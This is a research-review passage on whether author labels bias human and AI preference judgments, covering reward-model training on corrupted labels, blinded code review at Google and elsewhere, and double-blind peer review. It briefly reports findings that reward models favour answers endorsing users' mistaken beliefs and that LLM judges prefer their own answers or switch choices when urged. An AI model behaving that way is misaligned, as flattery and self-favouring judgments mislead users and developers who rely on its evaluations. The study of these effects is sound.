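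A reward model can learn to prefer a feature that raters never noticed. In the summarization task of Zhu and colleagues, the human summaries averaged 36 words and the AI summaries 44, with standard deviations of 10 and 9. If the lengths roughly follow a bell curve, a rule that labels summaries of more than 40 words AI-written and the rest human-written would be right about two times in three. A reward model trained on the choices of workers who saw correct labels could therefore learn to prefer shorter summaries. In the persuasion task, the human paragraphs averaged 256 words and the AI paragraphs 231, so the same bias toward human authors could teach a reward model to prefer longer paragraphs. Reward models can also learn subtler patterns than length. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found in *One Bias After Another* that current reward models favor or penalize the writing styles of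 particular language models.

The assistant's own training can then enlarge the effect. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) calculate this effect for a different hypothetical bias, caused by stressful working conditions. If a bias shifts the gap between two answers' scores by Δr, fully optimizing the assistant multiplies the odds of one answer over the other by e^(Δr/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. A shift of 0.28 multiplies the odds by 1.3 if λ is 1, and by 16 if λ is 0.1. Real training only approximates this optimum, so these factors show how strongly the result depends on the penalty and are not forecasts.

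Shapira and colleagues tested whether a gap in reward scores predicts how behavior changes. They used public reward models to score agreeing and correcting answers to prompts that contained a user's mistaken belief. The agreeing answers scored higher on average in roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The researchers then generated several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more candidates made the final answer more likely to endorse the mistake on prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less likely on the rest. If a reward model gives higher scores to one author's style, selecting answers this way should similarly make that style more common.

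### Randomly corrupted labels

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested how wrong labels affect a reward model. Wu used Anthropic's published preference data, with 160,800 comparisons for training and 8,552 for testing. Wu swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a random 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the training comparisons and left the test labels unchanged. Wu then trained two kinds of reward model on each version of the data, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion, using five random seeds for the smaller model and three for the larger.

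Wu measured the strength of the reward signal as the average gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers. According to a curve fitted to the results, swapping 16.3% of the labels halved this gap in the smaller model, and swapping 32.6% halved it in the larger one. Wu also measured pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the model scores the chosen answer higher. The smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped and by 4.5 points with 30%, and it dropped to chance only at 50%.

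The Bradley-Terry formula helps explain the difference. If 73% of raters prefer answer A, the formula gives A a lead of 1. If random swaps then reverse 30% of the labels, A wins 59% of them and its lead shrinks to 0.37. But accuracy depends only on which answer is ahead, and A stays ahead as long as fewer than half the labels are reversed.

Accuracy also does not reflect changes that offset each other. With 10% of the labels swapped, the smaller model changed its choice in about 11% of test pairs, but its accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, so nearly as many choices must have gone from wrong to right as from right to wrong. The correlation between length and score also rose, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% swapped.

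Wu then tested the corrupted reward models on best-of-N selection. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and each reward model picked the answer it scored highest among the first N, with N doubling from 1 to 64. A reward model trained on the original labels graded the picks. When the selecting model was also trained on those labels, choosing from more answers raised the grade by 0.335. The improvement shrank as corruption increased and disappeared at 50%, where the picks were no better than random. Yet every corrupted model gave its own picks higher scores as N grew, so a developer who saw only those scores would have thought selection was working. Because the grades came from another reward model, they show that the picks departed from the original labels. Human judgments would be stronger evidence that the answers got worse.

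The damage also depended on which labels were wrong. When Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the reward signal nearly vanished in both kinds of model. Reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Showing raters an author label would probably also affect close pairs most, but it would change only some of the votes on them, while Wu reversed every label in the group.

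All of these models were small by current standards, and the larger one tolerated about twice as much corruption. Wu estimates that the original labels already contained 10% to 15% noise, so the halving points measure only the errors added to it.

### Random errors and a shared bias

The halving points don't give a safe limit for the effect of author labels, because random swaps weaken a preference without reversing it. In the literary experiment, people who saw no author labels chose GPT-4's version 55.3% of the time. If 30% of those choices were randomly reversed, the share would fall to 52.1% and GPT-4 would still lead. Correct author labels lowered the share from 55.3% to 47.8%. That net change of 7.5 percentage points put the other text ahead because nearly all of the change went in one direction.

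Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, show that a small amount of consistent bias in the training data can shift a reward model's preferences. They removed examples with bold text or lists, which left 71,600 preference pairs, then added artificial pairs in which the two answers differed only in formatting and the formatted one always won. Adding about 500 pairs with lists, or 0.7% of the data, raised the reward model's preference for lists from 51% to 77.5%. In a separate run, the same share of pairs with bold text raised its preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%. By contrast, Wu's smaller model lost less than a point of accuracy when a random 10% of its labels were wrong.

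The two results measure different things, and Zhang and colleagues made their pattern unusually easy to learn. The two answers in each artificial pair differed only in formatting, which decided every preference. An author label changes some votes on pairs that also differ in quality, length and content. Their experiment therefore supports the claim that a small consistent bias can matter, but we can't use it to estimate how many labeled comparisons a reward model would need to learn an author's style.

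Collecting more labels reduces random error but not a shared bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give the example of a bias that affects 20% of labels and shifts those choices by 15 percentage points, which moves the overall preference from 50% to 53%, a shift of 0.12 in log-odds. The shift is the same for a thousand labels as for a million. Checking whether raters agree doesn't help either, because raters who all favor the same author will agree. These numbers are illustrative, but the same arithmetic would apply if a fifth of the raters could see or guess the author.

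Testing a reward model on held-out preferences may even make the bias look like an improvement. In the rephrasing task, a model that always picked the human text would match 48.8% of the choices made without author labels and 64.8% of those made with correct labels. If the test data, like the training data, came from screens that showed author labels, a reward model that had learned to recognize human writing would score better.

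Asking raters to explain their choices may not reveal the problem. In another part of Wu's study, 50 people compared pairs of AI answers and then explained some of their choices. In four of each person's 20 trials, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants didn't object in 91% of these trials, and in 21% they justified the choice with details found only in the rejected answer. Wu calls this choice blindness, after earlier experiments in which people defended choices of faces they hadn't made. The result suggests that raters could give sincere reasons for a preference without mentioning an author label that had influenced it. It doesn't show that participants' original choices were wrong, because the answers were swapped after those choices were made.

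When Wu falsely told LLM judges that they had picked the other answer, nine of 15 models accepted the claim in at most 1.5% of trials, while the other six accepted it in 4% to 33%. But when Wu correctly stated their choice and then urged them to reconsider, the median model changed its choice 91.4% of the time. A judge's choices can therefore depend on what the prompt includes about the answers as well as on the answers themselves.

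Showing correct labels to half of the raters and swapped labels to the other half would break the link between an author's style and the label. In the literary experiment, the results with correct and swapped labels average 54.7%, close to the 55.3% found without labels. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) uses a related method against other biases, adding training pairs in which the answer with the favored feature loses. Swapping author labels, however, would deceive raters in half of the comparisons, and withholding the labels could achieve much the same result without deception.

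Repairing a biased dataset afterwards is harder. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) repeats the formatting experiment and finds that deleting the affected examples removes only part of the bias and substantially lowers the reward model's performance on a general test.

### The missing comparison

The evidence for author blinding mainly lacks a direct comparison between reward models trained on blinded and unblinded labels for the same answers. The label experiments estimate β, and the corruption experiments show that reward models absorb errors in their training data, but it is still unknown how much of β ends up in the scores of new answers. Arithmetically, the share could range from none, if the texts carry no trace of who wrote them, to nearly all, if style identifies the author perfectly.

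The closest studies, such as *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, measure judges' choices but don't train a reward model on them. All eight judges in that paper favored their own answers with or without the models' names, so if developers used their rankings as training data, hiding the names would not remove the self-preference.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) points out that when labels are real model names, a judge may favor a label because it is the judge's own name or because that model has a good reputation. The same problem would affect a training comparison. The paper also reports that Marioriyad and colleagues (2025) found that judges preferred the label "Expert", followed by "Human", "LLM" and "Unknown". Marking an answer "author unknown" may therefore put it at a disadvantage, so a blinded comparison should leave out the author field.

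Shapira and colleagues suspect that reward models learn to agree with users more when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because that person may hold the mistaken belief expressed in the prompt. They propose a similar comparison, between labels from prompt writers and labels from independent raters for the same answers. It also remains untested.

Wu's results suggest that a direct comparison could detect fairly small differences. When Wu compared five reward models trained on corrupted labels with five trained on the original ones, a statistical test detected even 10% corruption, which had barely affected accuracy. The test requires clean labels as a reference, which developers normally don't have. For author bias, blinded labels for the same answers could serve as the reference, as long as raters couldn't recognize the authors from the text.

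## Do code reviewers judge the same change differently depending on its author?

Most software teams use code review, in which at least one other programmer reads a change, comments on it, and may ask for revisions before accepting it into the shared code. On GitHub, the largest site for open-source projects, a submitted change is called a pull request, and accepting it is called merging. A reviewer does much the same job as a rater, but judges one change against a standard instead of choosing between two. Any extra credit the reviewer gives a trusted author therefore can't cancel out, as it would in a comparison of two changes by the same author.

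Review tools usually show the author's name and often a photograph. Hiding these can make reviews fairer only if reviewers respond to them. Records of real reviews show how outcomes differ between authors, but researchers have to attribute identical code to different authors to find out whether the name causes the difference.

### Women and men on GitHub

*Gender differences and bias in open source* (Terrell, Kofink and colleagues, 2017) analyzed more than three million pull requests made between 2010 and 2015. GitHub doesn't ask users for their gender, so the researchers looked up their email addresses on Google+, a social network whose members gave their gender when they signed up. This identified 1.4 million people as women or men, about 35% of the GitHub users with a known email address.

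Projects merged 78.7% of the women's pull requests and 74.6% of the men's, although the researchers had expected women to do worse. The women's requests were larger, with a median of 29 added lines against 20, and referred slightly less often to a documented problem, so they did not look easier to accept. The gap was smaller among outsiders (people who were neither owners nor authorized collaborators of the project), with projects merging 62.1% of the women's requests and 60.7% of the men's.

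Terrell and colleagues then compared users whose profiles revealed their gender with users whose profiles did not. A revealing profile had a picture and a name that software could confidently classify. A neutral one had a computer-generated pattern instead of a picture, and a name that neither the software nor a panel of students could classify. Among insiders, women had about the same acceptance rate with either kind of profile, perhaps because their colleagues already knew them. Among outsiders, women's acceptance rate was 12.0% lower when their gender was visible, which put it below the rate for men whose gender was visible.

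Men's acceptance rate was also lower when their gender was visible, by 3.8%. A bias against women would not explain that, so the two kinds of profile probably differ in other ways. People choose whether to upload a photograph, and those who do may submit different changes from those who don't. To reduce this problem, the researchers matched requests by women with similar requests by men, based on factors such as the size of the change, the type of file and the author's number of previous requests. In the matched data, women and men with neutral profiles had about the same acceptance rate. Among people whose gender was visible, men's acceptance rate was 1.2% higher than women's. That gap is much smaller than the 12.0% drop suggests. The matching also left so few neutral profiles that the comparison with them is imprecise.

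Matching can't establish the cause either, because Terrell and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality and did not match requests by project or reviewer. They acknowledge that their data do not prove bias, and they do not recommend blinding or any other remedy.

### Pushback at Google

Outsiders on GitHub are often strangers to their reviewers, whereas most reviewers at Google work on the same team as the author. In *The Pushback Effects of Race, Ethnicity, Gender, and Age in Code Review*, Murphy-Hill and Cheng (2022) examined more than two million reviews from the first half of 2019, of changes by over 30,000 authors in the United States. They studied pushback, which they define as needless personal conflict while a reviewer is holding up a change. They could not ask engineers about every review, so they inferred pushback from three signs that had predicted engineers' complaints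 in earlier research: many rounds of revision, long reviewing time, and long hours spent by the author addressing the reviewer's concerns. A typical high-pushback review had more than nine rounds and took the author nearly two hours.

In reviews within a team, the odds of pushback were 21% higher for women than for men. Compared with White engineers, the odds were 54% higher for Black engineers, 42% higher for Asian engineers, and 15% higher for Hispanic or Latino engineers. The odds for authors aged 60 or over were more than three times those for authors aged 18 to 24. These estimates adjust for the size of the change, the number of reviewers, and the author's rank and years at the company, among other factors.

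The researchers had predicted that Asian engineers would get less pushback because reviewers would favor authors who fit the stereotype of a good programmer, but the result contradicted this. They suggest that some of these engineers speak English as a second language and need longer to explain their changes. Pushback was measured in rounds and minutes, so this delay would be counted as pushback even if the author's name were hidden. Like the GitHub data, the Google data don't include the quality of the code.

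Murphy-Hill and Cheng estimate that excess pushback takes up more than 1,000 hours of Google engineers' time a day, about 4% of the time they spend responding to reviewers' comments. They predicted how many rounds of review each change would have needed if a White man had written it, and counted any additional rounds as excess. The estimate therefore includes differences with innocent causes as well as bias. *Using research to make code review more equitable* (Murphy-Hill, 2022) presents anonymous review as one way to reduce this lost time, but *Engineering Impacts of Anonymous Author Code Review* (Murphy-Hill, Dicker and colleagues) did not test whether it reduces bias.

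### Identical code from women, men and machines

In *Biases and Differences in Code Review using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking* (2020), Huang, Leach and colleagues presented each of 60 short, human-written pull requests from real projects as the work of a woman, a man or an automatic repair program. Thirty-seven computer science students reviewed the requests inside a brain scanner fitted with an eye tracker. They saw the supposed author's picture for five seconds, then had 25 seconds to read the request and accept or reject it. The researchers chose photographs of women and men of similar age and attractiveness, and they did not tell the students that the study was about authors.

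Students accepted 84.4% of the requests with a woman's picture, 79.7% of those with a man's and 78.0% of those attributed to a machine. The differences were statistically significant but small, with a Cramér's V (a measure of association from 0 to 1) below 0.1. The log-odds of acceptance were 0.32 higher with a woman's picture than with a man's, which is close to the label effect of 0.28 among readers of literary exercises. The effect favored women here, but outsiders on GitHub did worse when they were visibly women.

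The evidence of bias against machines is weaker. Huang and colleagues report that students were 4% less likely to accept code from a machine than from a person, but the 4% is relative to the average for women and men. Acceptance rates for machines and men differed by only 1.7 percentage points. If the 1,722 decisions were spread evenly over the three labels, chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

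Comparing any two labels also partly means comparing different requests, because each request carried only two of the three labels, one for each half of the students. Random assignment makes the groups of requests similar on average, but with only 60 requests, one group could still contain better code than another.

After the scan, the students described how changes labelled as machine-written differed from those labelled as human-written. People had written all the changes, but the students made 23 remarks that the machine's were worse and eight that they were better. One student called the machine's changes "more confusing and harder to read". Of the 37 students, 35 said they had noticed no difference between code by women and code by men, even though their decisions differed more between those two groups of authors than between men and machines.

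In a smaller experiment, *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review* (2020), Bertram, Hong and colleagues had ten students spend up to ten minutes on each of six fixes to a charting program. The researchers randomly attributed three fixes to a repair program called jGenProg and three to a programmer called David Gilbert. The label made no significant difference to acceptance, but with 60 reviews the experiment could have detected only a very large effect. Students rated the style and readability of "Gilbert's" fixes higher, but rated the overall quality of "jGenProg's" fixes higher and were more willing to trust jGenProg with a critical task. They spent more time looking at the code when a fix was attributed to Gilbert, and more time looking at the tests when it was attributed to jGenProg.

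### Job titles and AI assistance

Programmers rarely worked with automatic repair programs in 2020, but by 2025 many used AI every day. That autumn, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, had 447 Microsoft engineers review the same four pieces of code, for 1,788 reviews in all. They randomly attributed each piece to either a Level 1 engineer, the lowest rank in the study, or a much more senior Principal engineer. They also varied whether the description of the change said that AI had helped write the code or that it had not.

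The engineers rated the code and its author's competence. Disclosing AI use had no detectable effect on either rating. It changed the competence rating by −0.034 (95% confidence interval −0.130 to 0.061) on a scale where 1 is about one standard deviation. The senior title raised the competence rating by 0.178 and the code rating by 0.148, but did not affect how many comments reviewers left or whether they would recommend hiring the author. Butler and colleagues did not ask whether reviewers would accept the change, so the experiment can't show whether a title would affect that decision.

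The author's title was more prominent than the AI disclosure. The title stayed at the top of the page beside a name and a picture, while the disclosure was one sentence in the description. The researchers did not directly check who had noticed the disclosure. Participants mentioned AI in 28 of 238 written remarks on code with the AI label and in 7 of 236 on code without it, so at least some noticed it. A reviewer's failure to mention a label is weak evidence that they missed it. Butler and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study by Ford and colleagues in which every participant looked at the authors' pictures but only 2% reported doing so.

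Other experiments on seniority and AI use give mixed results. *Exploring Social Signals in Code Review* varied the author's stated experience, which, according to Butler and colleagues, affected how long reviewers spent on a change but not how they rated its quality. The reviewers were students, who may care less about rank than employees do. Butler and colleagues also describe a study by Gai and colleagues at a large Chinese technology company, where reviewers rated engineers as 9% less competent if they used AI. The penalty was 0.46 standard deviations among reviewers who had not adopted AI and only 0.02 among those who had. At Microsoft, 97.8% of participants used AI to write code, so familiarity could explain why no penalty appeared there. However, the companies also differ in other ways, and neither experiment compared the same reviewers before and after they adopted AI.

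These experiments described AI as a person's assistant. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues (not the paper on Arena), 385 developers decided whether to accept a revision labeled as written by a human or an AI. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) report in *Plausible Is Not Enough* that the label had no statistically supported effect, but that reviewers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

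However, in a survey of 239 practitioners in 31 countries by Rahman and colleagues, 64.9% reported less initial trust in AI-authored pull requests than in human-authored ones. If doubts remained at the end of a review, 43.9% said they would block an AI-authored change and 19.4% a human-authored one. The survey doesn't isolate the effect of the label, because respondents were thinking about AI-authored code in general, which may contain different errors. It also records only what people say they would do, and the developers in the experiment by Singh and colleagues may have had the same doubts without acting on them.

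### The author's record as evidence

A reviewer who treats authors differently may be making a reasonable inference. Suppose that 10% of an experienced author's changes and 30% of a newcomer's contain a serious bug, and that a careful reading catches half of these bugs. If the reviewer reads a change and finds nothing wrong, the chance that it still contains a bug is

(0.10 × 0.5) / (0.10 × 0.5 + 0.90) ≈ 5%

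for the experienced author, and about 18% for the newcomer by the same calculation. The reviewer could sensibly accept the first change and ask for more tests of the second, even if the two were identical. If a reading caught 95% of bugs, the chances would fall to about 0.6% and 2%, and the author's record would hardly matter. This explanation therefore predicts that author labels will have the most influence on things that reviewers can't easily check.

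There is some evidence that reviewers judge changes differently depending on who wrote them. Respondents to the survey by Rahman and colleagues relied less on an author's track record when judging AI-authored changes, and more on the expertise of the person who had prompted the AI. They also gave higher priority to inspecting the tests and running the code themselves. Students in the experiment by Bertram and colleagues likewise looked more at the tests when they thought a program had written the fix. An author's reputation can also carry information about quality, as votes on comments with hidden usernames suggested.

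The readability ratings are harder to explain this way. Reviewers can judge readability by reading the code, but they may not be able to tell whether it has a hidden security flaw. If the Microsoft engineers had used seniority only as evidence about what they couldn't see, it should have affected their security ratings more than their readability ratings. The effects were 0.123 for security and 0.142 for readability, which are too close to rank with confidence but don't show the larger effect on security that this explanation predicts. Students in both of the 2020 experiments also described code as less readable when they thought a machine had written it. These results look more like a halo effect, in which a general impression of the author affects judgments of particular qualities.

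A person's own record is also a much better guide to their code than their gender. On GitHub, projects merged women's pull requests more often than men's overall, and in the matched data, women and men with gender-neutral profiles had theirs merged at about the same rate. These figures give reviewers no reason to be more suspicious of a woman's code, although they reflect earlier reviewers' decisions and don't measure quality independently.

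Butler and colleagues roughly estimated how much of the seniority difference at Google is bias. Junior engineers there had about 2.6 times the odds of high pushback that engineers three levels above them had, which the researchers converted to a difference of 0.53 standard deviations. In their own experiment, a senior title raised competence ratings by 0.178 standard deviations, so about 33% of the difference at Google could come from reviewers treating identical code differently. The rest could reflect real differences in the code or the tasks. Using ratings of the code instead of the coder would lower the estimate to about 28%. Both figures compare ratings in a short exercise with delays in real reviews, and Butler and colleagues consider their 33% estimate reliable only to an order of magnitude.

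The same uncertainty would apply to preference labels for code. A rater who can't test two programs might choose the one from the model with the better record, and might often be right. Hiding the models' names would then remove useful evidence along with any bias. But if raters see the names, the reward model could learn to reward the trusted model's coding style, even in programs that don't work.

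## What happened when code reviewers could not see the author's name?

Two technology companies reacted differently in 2017 to the study of women's and men's pull requests on GitHub. At Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, Tomislav Jovanovic built a browser extension that hides the author's name on GitHub and on Mozilla's tracking site, Bugzilla. Reviewers can uncover the name. They can also flag a finished review as done in "blind mode", and Mozilla hoped these flags would help it learn whose code was accepted and how long reviews took. Mozilla described early feedback as "overwhelmingly positive", but Murphy-Hill and colleagues report that nobody has evaluated the extension. GNUzilla's catalogue lists the extension's last update as May 2018, and the download page for Jovanovic's *Blind Code Reviews* shows two users.

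Facebook's head of engineering, Jay Parikh, rejected the idea of hiding authors' names from code reviewers. According to Moguldom's *Facebook Says Its Female Coders Are Not Victims Of Gender Bias*, he doubted that bias could be "easily addressed in mechanical ways" and called hiding names "counterproductive from an engineering perspective". Murphy-Hill and colleagues knew of no evidence for or against this claim, so they ran an experiment at Google.

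### Two weeks of anonymous review at Google

In early 2019, the researchers built a browser extension that removed the author's username from Google's review tool and from the emails it sends. They invited 1,650 engineers to take part for about two weeks, and 439 volunteered. They randomly assigned 330 volunteers to an anonymous group and 109 to a control group that still saw names. In the anonymous group, 300 engineers reported on 5,217 reviews, and in the control group, 95 reported on 1,935. The engineers who wrote the changes saw nothing unusual and did not know that their reviewers were in an experiment.

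Murphy-Hill and colleagues wanted to know whether anonymous review was practical. They examined whether reviewers could still tell who the author was, whether reviews became slower or worse, and whether people thought the reviews were fair. They say that they did not test whether hiding names reduces bias, and that such a test would probably need a larger study. The reports could not show which changes reviewers turned down, because the form appeared only after a reviewer had approved a change.

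The form asked reviewers how certain they were of the author's identity and, unless they were uncertain, asked them to name the author. The answers varied greatly by type of review. An ordinary review usually goes to a teammate. Authors who have not yet shown that they know Google's conventions for a programming language also need a "readability" review from an engineer who has. A queue assigns these reviewers at random, often from hundreds of candidates, so they rarely know the author.

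| Reviewer's answer | Ordinary reviews | Readability reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Named the author correctly | 76.6% | 4.6% |
| Uncertain | 21.3% | 95.1% |
| Named the wrong person | 2.1% | 0.4% |

In ordinary reviews, 97% of the reviewers who named an author were right. Some of those who chose "uncertain" might also have guessed correctly if the form had required a name.

Reviewers often gave several reasons for knowing the author. About 53% of the reasons came from the change itself, such as the part of the code it affected or its programming language and style. Another 24% involved contact with the author, usually a message from the author about the change. Gaps in the anonymization made up 11%, such as a link in the description to a design document with the author's name on it. A further 5% came from deduction. If the tool showed that a change didn't need an owner's approval, the author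 had to be one of the owners of that code.

Better software could close some of the gaps, but it can't stop a reviewer from knowing what a teammate is working on. That knowledge would make bias much harder to test for. Reviewers couldn't identify the author in about 23% of ordinary reviews. If hiding a name changes only those reviews, the average effect would be about a quarter of the effect of complete anonymity. The number of reviews needed to detect an effect grows with the inverse square of its size, so a study would need about 18 times as many reviews as it would under complete anonymity.

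Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest that anonymity might help even when reviewers recognize the author. A missing name could remind them to judge the code on its merits, and a reviewer who is 95% sure who the author is might behave differently because of the remaining doubt. They did not test either idea. They also argue that anonymous review is fairer "by construction" because it excludes irrelevant personal details as far as possible, although in most ordinary reviews the reviewer still knew who the author was.

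### Speed, quality and perceived fairness

Active review time is the time a reviewer spends reading, commenting on or otherwise working on a change. It rose from 3.5 minutes before the experiment to 4.4 during it in the anonymous group, and from 4.1 to 4.5 in the control group. Murphy-Hill and colleagues used a regression to adjust for the size of the change, the reviewer's seniority and other factors, and found no significant difference between the groups (p = 0.346). Both groups may have slowed down because they knew they were in a study. But the regression, as the paper describes it, pools the periods before, during and after the experiment, so it could have missed a slowdown that affected the anonymous group only while names were hidden.

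Within the anonymous group, reviews took 34% longer than before the experiment when reviewers were very certain who the author was, and 16% less time when they were uncertain. The researchers doubted that anonymity itself made reviews faster, and wrote to 15 reviewers who had often been uncertain. Most of the 14 who replied said that changes by people they didn't know tended to be simpler, such as library upgrades or routine configuration. Only one said they commented less because they didn't know the author. Comparing reviews in which blinding worked with reviews in which it failed therefore doesn't isolate the effect of blinding, because the changes themselves differ. Preference labels would have the same problem if some models were easier to recognize than others.

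Reviewers' impressions of their speed were less favorable than the measurements. After individual reviews, they said in 89% of cases that anonymity had made no difference to speed. But at the end of the experiment, 36% said it had slowed them down overall, while 5% said it had sped them up, and 55% expected to work more slowly if Google adopted anonymous review permanently.

75% reported no overall effect on quality, 18% an improvement and 7% a decline. The researchers also counted rollbacks, in which engineers undo a change after it has entered the shared code. Changes reviewed by the anonymous group were no more likely to be rolled back during the experiment than before or after it. In the control group, the odds of a rollback rose by 1% to 2%, which was statistically significant but too small to matter much. Anonymity did no visible harm, although counting rollbacks doesn't capture flaws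 that nobody notices or considers worth undoing.

Most reviewers (66%) thought anonymity had no overall effect on fairness, while 31% thought it had made their reviews fairer and 1% thought it had made them less fair. The researchers also asked authors whether reviewers had treated them as fairly as they expected. In the anonymous group, they surveyed only authors whose reviewers had been unsure who the author was. In ordinary reviews, 5.6% of the authors surveyed in the anonymous group and 6.6% of those in the control group felt they had been treated more fairly than expected. In both groups, 0.7% felt they had been treated less fairly.

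In readability reviews, only 6.5% of authors with anonymous reviews reported fairer treatment than expected, against 17.1% in the control group, where reviewers could see authors' names. The researchers then surveyed authors whose readability reviewers had not taken part in the experiment, and 9.5% reported fairer treatment than expected. This group differed significantly from the control group but not from the anonymous group, so the control reviewers had behaved unusually. The researchers ruled out several explanations, including the possibility that a few reviewers had earned most of the favorable ratings, but did not find the cause. Control reviewers may have become more careful because the form asked them, after every approval, how knowing the author had affected the fairness of their review.

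### What reviewers lost

Murphy-Hill and colleagues asked engineers about the main benefit of anonymous review. Of the 198 who answered, 36% said they had noticed no benefit or weren't sure. A third said they had reviewed more thoroughly because they couldn't rely on the author's expertise, and 23% mentioned less bias. One engineer admitted to being more willing to approve changes by people they trusted, even without fully understanding the code.

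The most common drawback, which 48% of 233 engineers mentioned, was missing context. Reviewers wanted to know why someone had made a change, how urgent it was and how well the author knew that part of the code. Another 21% said that anonymity made it harder to settle a point in conversation, and 15% said that it slowed them down. Some also missed being able to adapt their feedback to the author, for example by explaining more to a new employee.

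Reviewers could reveal the author by pressing a button, but did so in only 47 of more than 5,100 reviews. Some had to check whether the author was allowed to make the change. In one case, an author had added their own name to the list of people who control a piece of code, and the extension had hidden the name. Two reviewers only wanted to thank the author.

Murphy-Hill and colleagues recommend keeping this button, showing the author's time zone, and revealing the name once the reviewer approves the change. They suggest starting with reviews in which the reviewer has little background knowledge, such as readability reviews or, in open-source projects, pull requests from newcomers.

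### AI-written code without a source label

No study since then appears to have compared bias in code review with and without names. The closest later study is METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), which hid authors' identities for another purpose. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, wanted to know whether code that passes an automated test is good enough for a real project. The test was SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 problems from open-source projects. Four maintainers (programmers who decide what enters a project's code) from three of those projects reviewed 296 patches (proposed changes) by AI models and 47 by people.

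METR did not tell the maintainers where any patch came from. The maintainers knew that people had written some of the patches and that the patches had passed automated tests, but they did not know that the projects had already accepted all the human patches. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, which METR used as its baseline. Even relative to that baseline, the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI patches that had passed the tests.

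This result can't show whether blinding changed any decisions, because no maintainers reviewed the same patches with source labels. METR also acknowledges that the maintainers may have worked out the source. They might have remembered a human patch from their own project, and AI-written code often contains characteristic mistakes or stylistic habits. METR had removed debugging files from the AI patches so that maintainers wouldn't mark the patches down for them, which probably also removed a clue. But its description of the review form doesn't mention asking maintainers who they thought had written each patch. Some rejections for poor code quality could therefore reflect distrust of code that looked AI-written.

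### A randomized comparison at WSDM 2017

Scientific peer review offers better evidence on whether blinding changes decisions. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, compared single-blind review, in which reviewers can see the authors' names, with double-blind review, in which they can't. They randomly divided the reviewers for a conference on web search and data mining into two equal groups and showed the authors' names and affiliations to only one group. Two reviewers from each group then reviewed each of the 500 papers.

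When reviewers saw names, the odds of a positive review were 1.63 times as high for papers by famous authors as when names were hidden, 1.58 times as high for papers from top universities and 2.10 times as high for papers from top companies. If a paper had a 25% chance of a positive review with names hidden, showing them would raise that chance to about 35%, 35% or 41%, respectively. In log-odds, these effects range from 0.46 to 0.74, within the range of 0.28 to 0.81 calculated earlier for people in the label experiments. The odds for papers with a female author were 0.78 times as high when reviewers saw names, but this difference was statistically significant only when Tomkins and colleagues combined it with results from other experiments.

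Names also affected which papers people reviewed. At many conferences, reviewers look through titles and abstracts and "bid" for papers they would like to review. Those who saw names bid for 22% fewer papers and favored papers from top institutions, so they may have chosen some papers for their authors rather than their topics. Tomkins and colleagues acknowledge that the difference in scores could partly come from differences in who reviewed which paper. They ended the experiment before reviewers discussed the papers, so it doesn't show how many acceptances names would have changed.

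*On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* (2019) raises a more serious objection. It shows that the statistical test used at WSDM can report a nonexistent bias at least 50% of the time, even when set to do so less than 5% of the time. The WSDM result may still be true, but its small p-values are weaker evidence than they appear. WSDM adopted double-blind review from 2018.

### Other evidence from peer review

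Tomkins and colleagues describe two earlier experiments that also found that names mattered, but not for the same authors. Okike and colleagues sent reviewers for an orthopedics journal an invented manuscript that listed two past presidents of the profession's American academy as its authors. Of the 119 reviewers who completed a review, those who saw the names were significantly more favorable. Blank had randomly assigned 1,498 papers at an economics journal to single-blind or double-blind review. Authors at middle-ranking institutions did better when reviewers saw names, while those at the top and bottom did about equally well either way. This pattern doesn't fit a simple preference for prestige, which would have helped authors at the top institutions most.

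In the best-known demonstration, Peters and Ceci resubmitted 12 published papers to the journals that had printed them, under false names and invented institutions. Editors and reviewers spotted three, and the journals rejected eight of the other nine. Peters and Ceci did not resubmit any papers under the original names for comparison, so the rejections, which look like prejudice against unknown authors, could instead reflect how much reviewers disagree. When a machine learning conference had two committees assess the same papers, the results implied that a second selection would accept only 38% to 64% of the papers accepted in the first. Unreliable judgment could also explain why METR's maintainers rejected so many patches that their projects had accepted.

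More recent evidence comes from ICLR, a machine learning conference that switched to double-blind review in 2018. *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?* (2021) analyzed 5,027 submissions and found that the scores of the most prestigious authors fell significantly after the switch. Papers rejected before the switch also received more citations than those rejected after it, which suggests that double-blind review was better at identifying weak papers. Before-and-after comparisons can mislead, however, because other things change at the same time. The journal *Behavioral Ecology* published more papers with female first authors after it introduced double-blind review, but *The cases for and against double-blind reviews* found no evidence of an increase relative to four single-blind journals.

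At a theoretical computer science conference in 2023, reviewers submitted reviews without seeing authors' names, then saw the names and could revise their reviews. *The Role of Author Identities in Peer Review* (Shah, 2023) analyzed 451 of these reviews, excluding those whose writers could already see another review of the paper. Only 7.1% of the scores changed, and the changes had almost no correlation with the rank of the authors' institutions (0.019, p = 0.72).

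Breaking down Shah's figures makes the names look even less important. Reviewers who had already known who the authors were changed 6 of 110 scores (5.5%), while those who had not known changed 19 of 254 (7.5%). The names were new only to the second group, so many of the changes probably had other causes. But people may be reluctant to revise a score they have already given, especially when they know someone will analyze the changes, so the names might have had more influence if reviewers had seen them from the start.

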